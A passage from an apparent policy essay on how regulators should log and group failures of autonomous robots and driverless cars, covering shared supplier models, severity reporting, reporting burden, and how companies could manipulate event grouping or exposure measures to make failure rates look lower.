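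Each maker should keep its own cause entry at first, since its fine-tuning may have removed the flaw. If the supplier's original model shows the same fault in a test, the regulator can link the makers' entries to a shared one. Robots from makers that haven't run the test would count as "possibly exposed". The events can then be added up, but exposure can be combined only if the makers measure it the same way; miles driven by delivery robots can't be meaningfully added to boxes packed by warehouse robots.

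One cluster at each of two makers would also look like two independent warnings. If the shared model caused both clusters, they are one warning about that model and a much stronger reason to check every other maker that uses it.

### Objections to the linked record

Reports that group failures together can hide how serious the failures were. Salako and Muhammad examined a related problem in a program that monitors a driverless car and decides whether to intervene. In their example, the program makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two unnecessary interventions and two failures to intervene when the car is in danger. A log that recorded only "four failures" would conceal the difference. They found that such data can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

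A cause entry that gives only "12 events" would have the same flaw. The entry should list the events by severity and show the worst outcome, and a death or serious injury should always have its own full report. Keeping the individual event entries matters most, because analysts can combine them later but can't recover details that nobody saved.

The opposite worry is that individual entries would overwhelm the regulator. NHTSA assumes that each crash report takes two hours. At that rate, reporting the 1,593 stops that Waymo counted during San Francisco's blackout would take almost 3,200 hours, a sixth of the time NHTSA expects all companies to spend on such reports in a year. The solution is to keep the event entries short and generate them automatically from the robots' logs, with one written explanation for each cause. The regulator's staff would read the explanations and search the event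 entries when something looked wrong.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies benefit from choosing how failures are grouped. A company can merge unrelated failures to claim that it has had only one problem, or split related ones to keep each group below a reporting threshold. It could also cite the effective number to argue that 13 events with one cause are statistically a single event. That would be fair in a forecast of how often new faults will arise, but it has no bearing on whether the cars need a remedy, and a single defect in 3,871 cars is a strong reason to act.

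Regulators should therefore be able to regroup the events, and published figures should cover every reasonable grouping. For the spring freeway events, the published figures would be 13 events, one to three causes, and an effective number between 1 and 2.25. Readers will then be able to see when a company's claim holds only under the grouping it prefers.

A company can manipulate exposure in the same way. If 5 percent of a fleet's miles are on freeways, dividing freeway failures by total miles makes the failure rate look 20 times lower than it is on freeways. The company should have to choose the exposure measure when it opens the cause entry, before anyone has calculated a rate.
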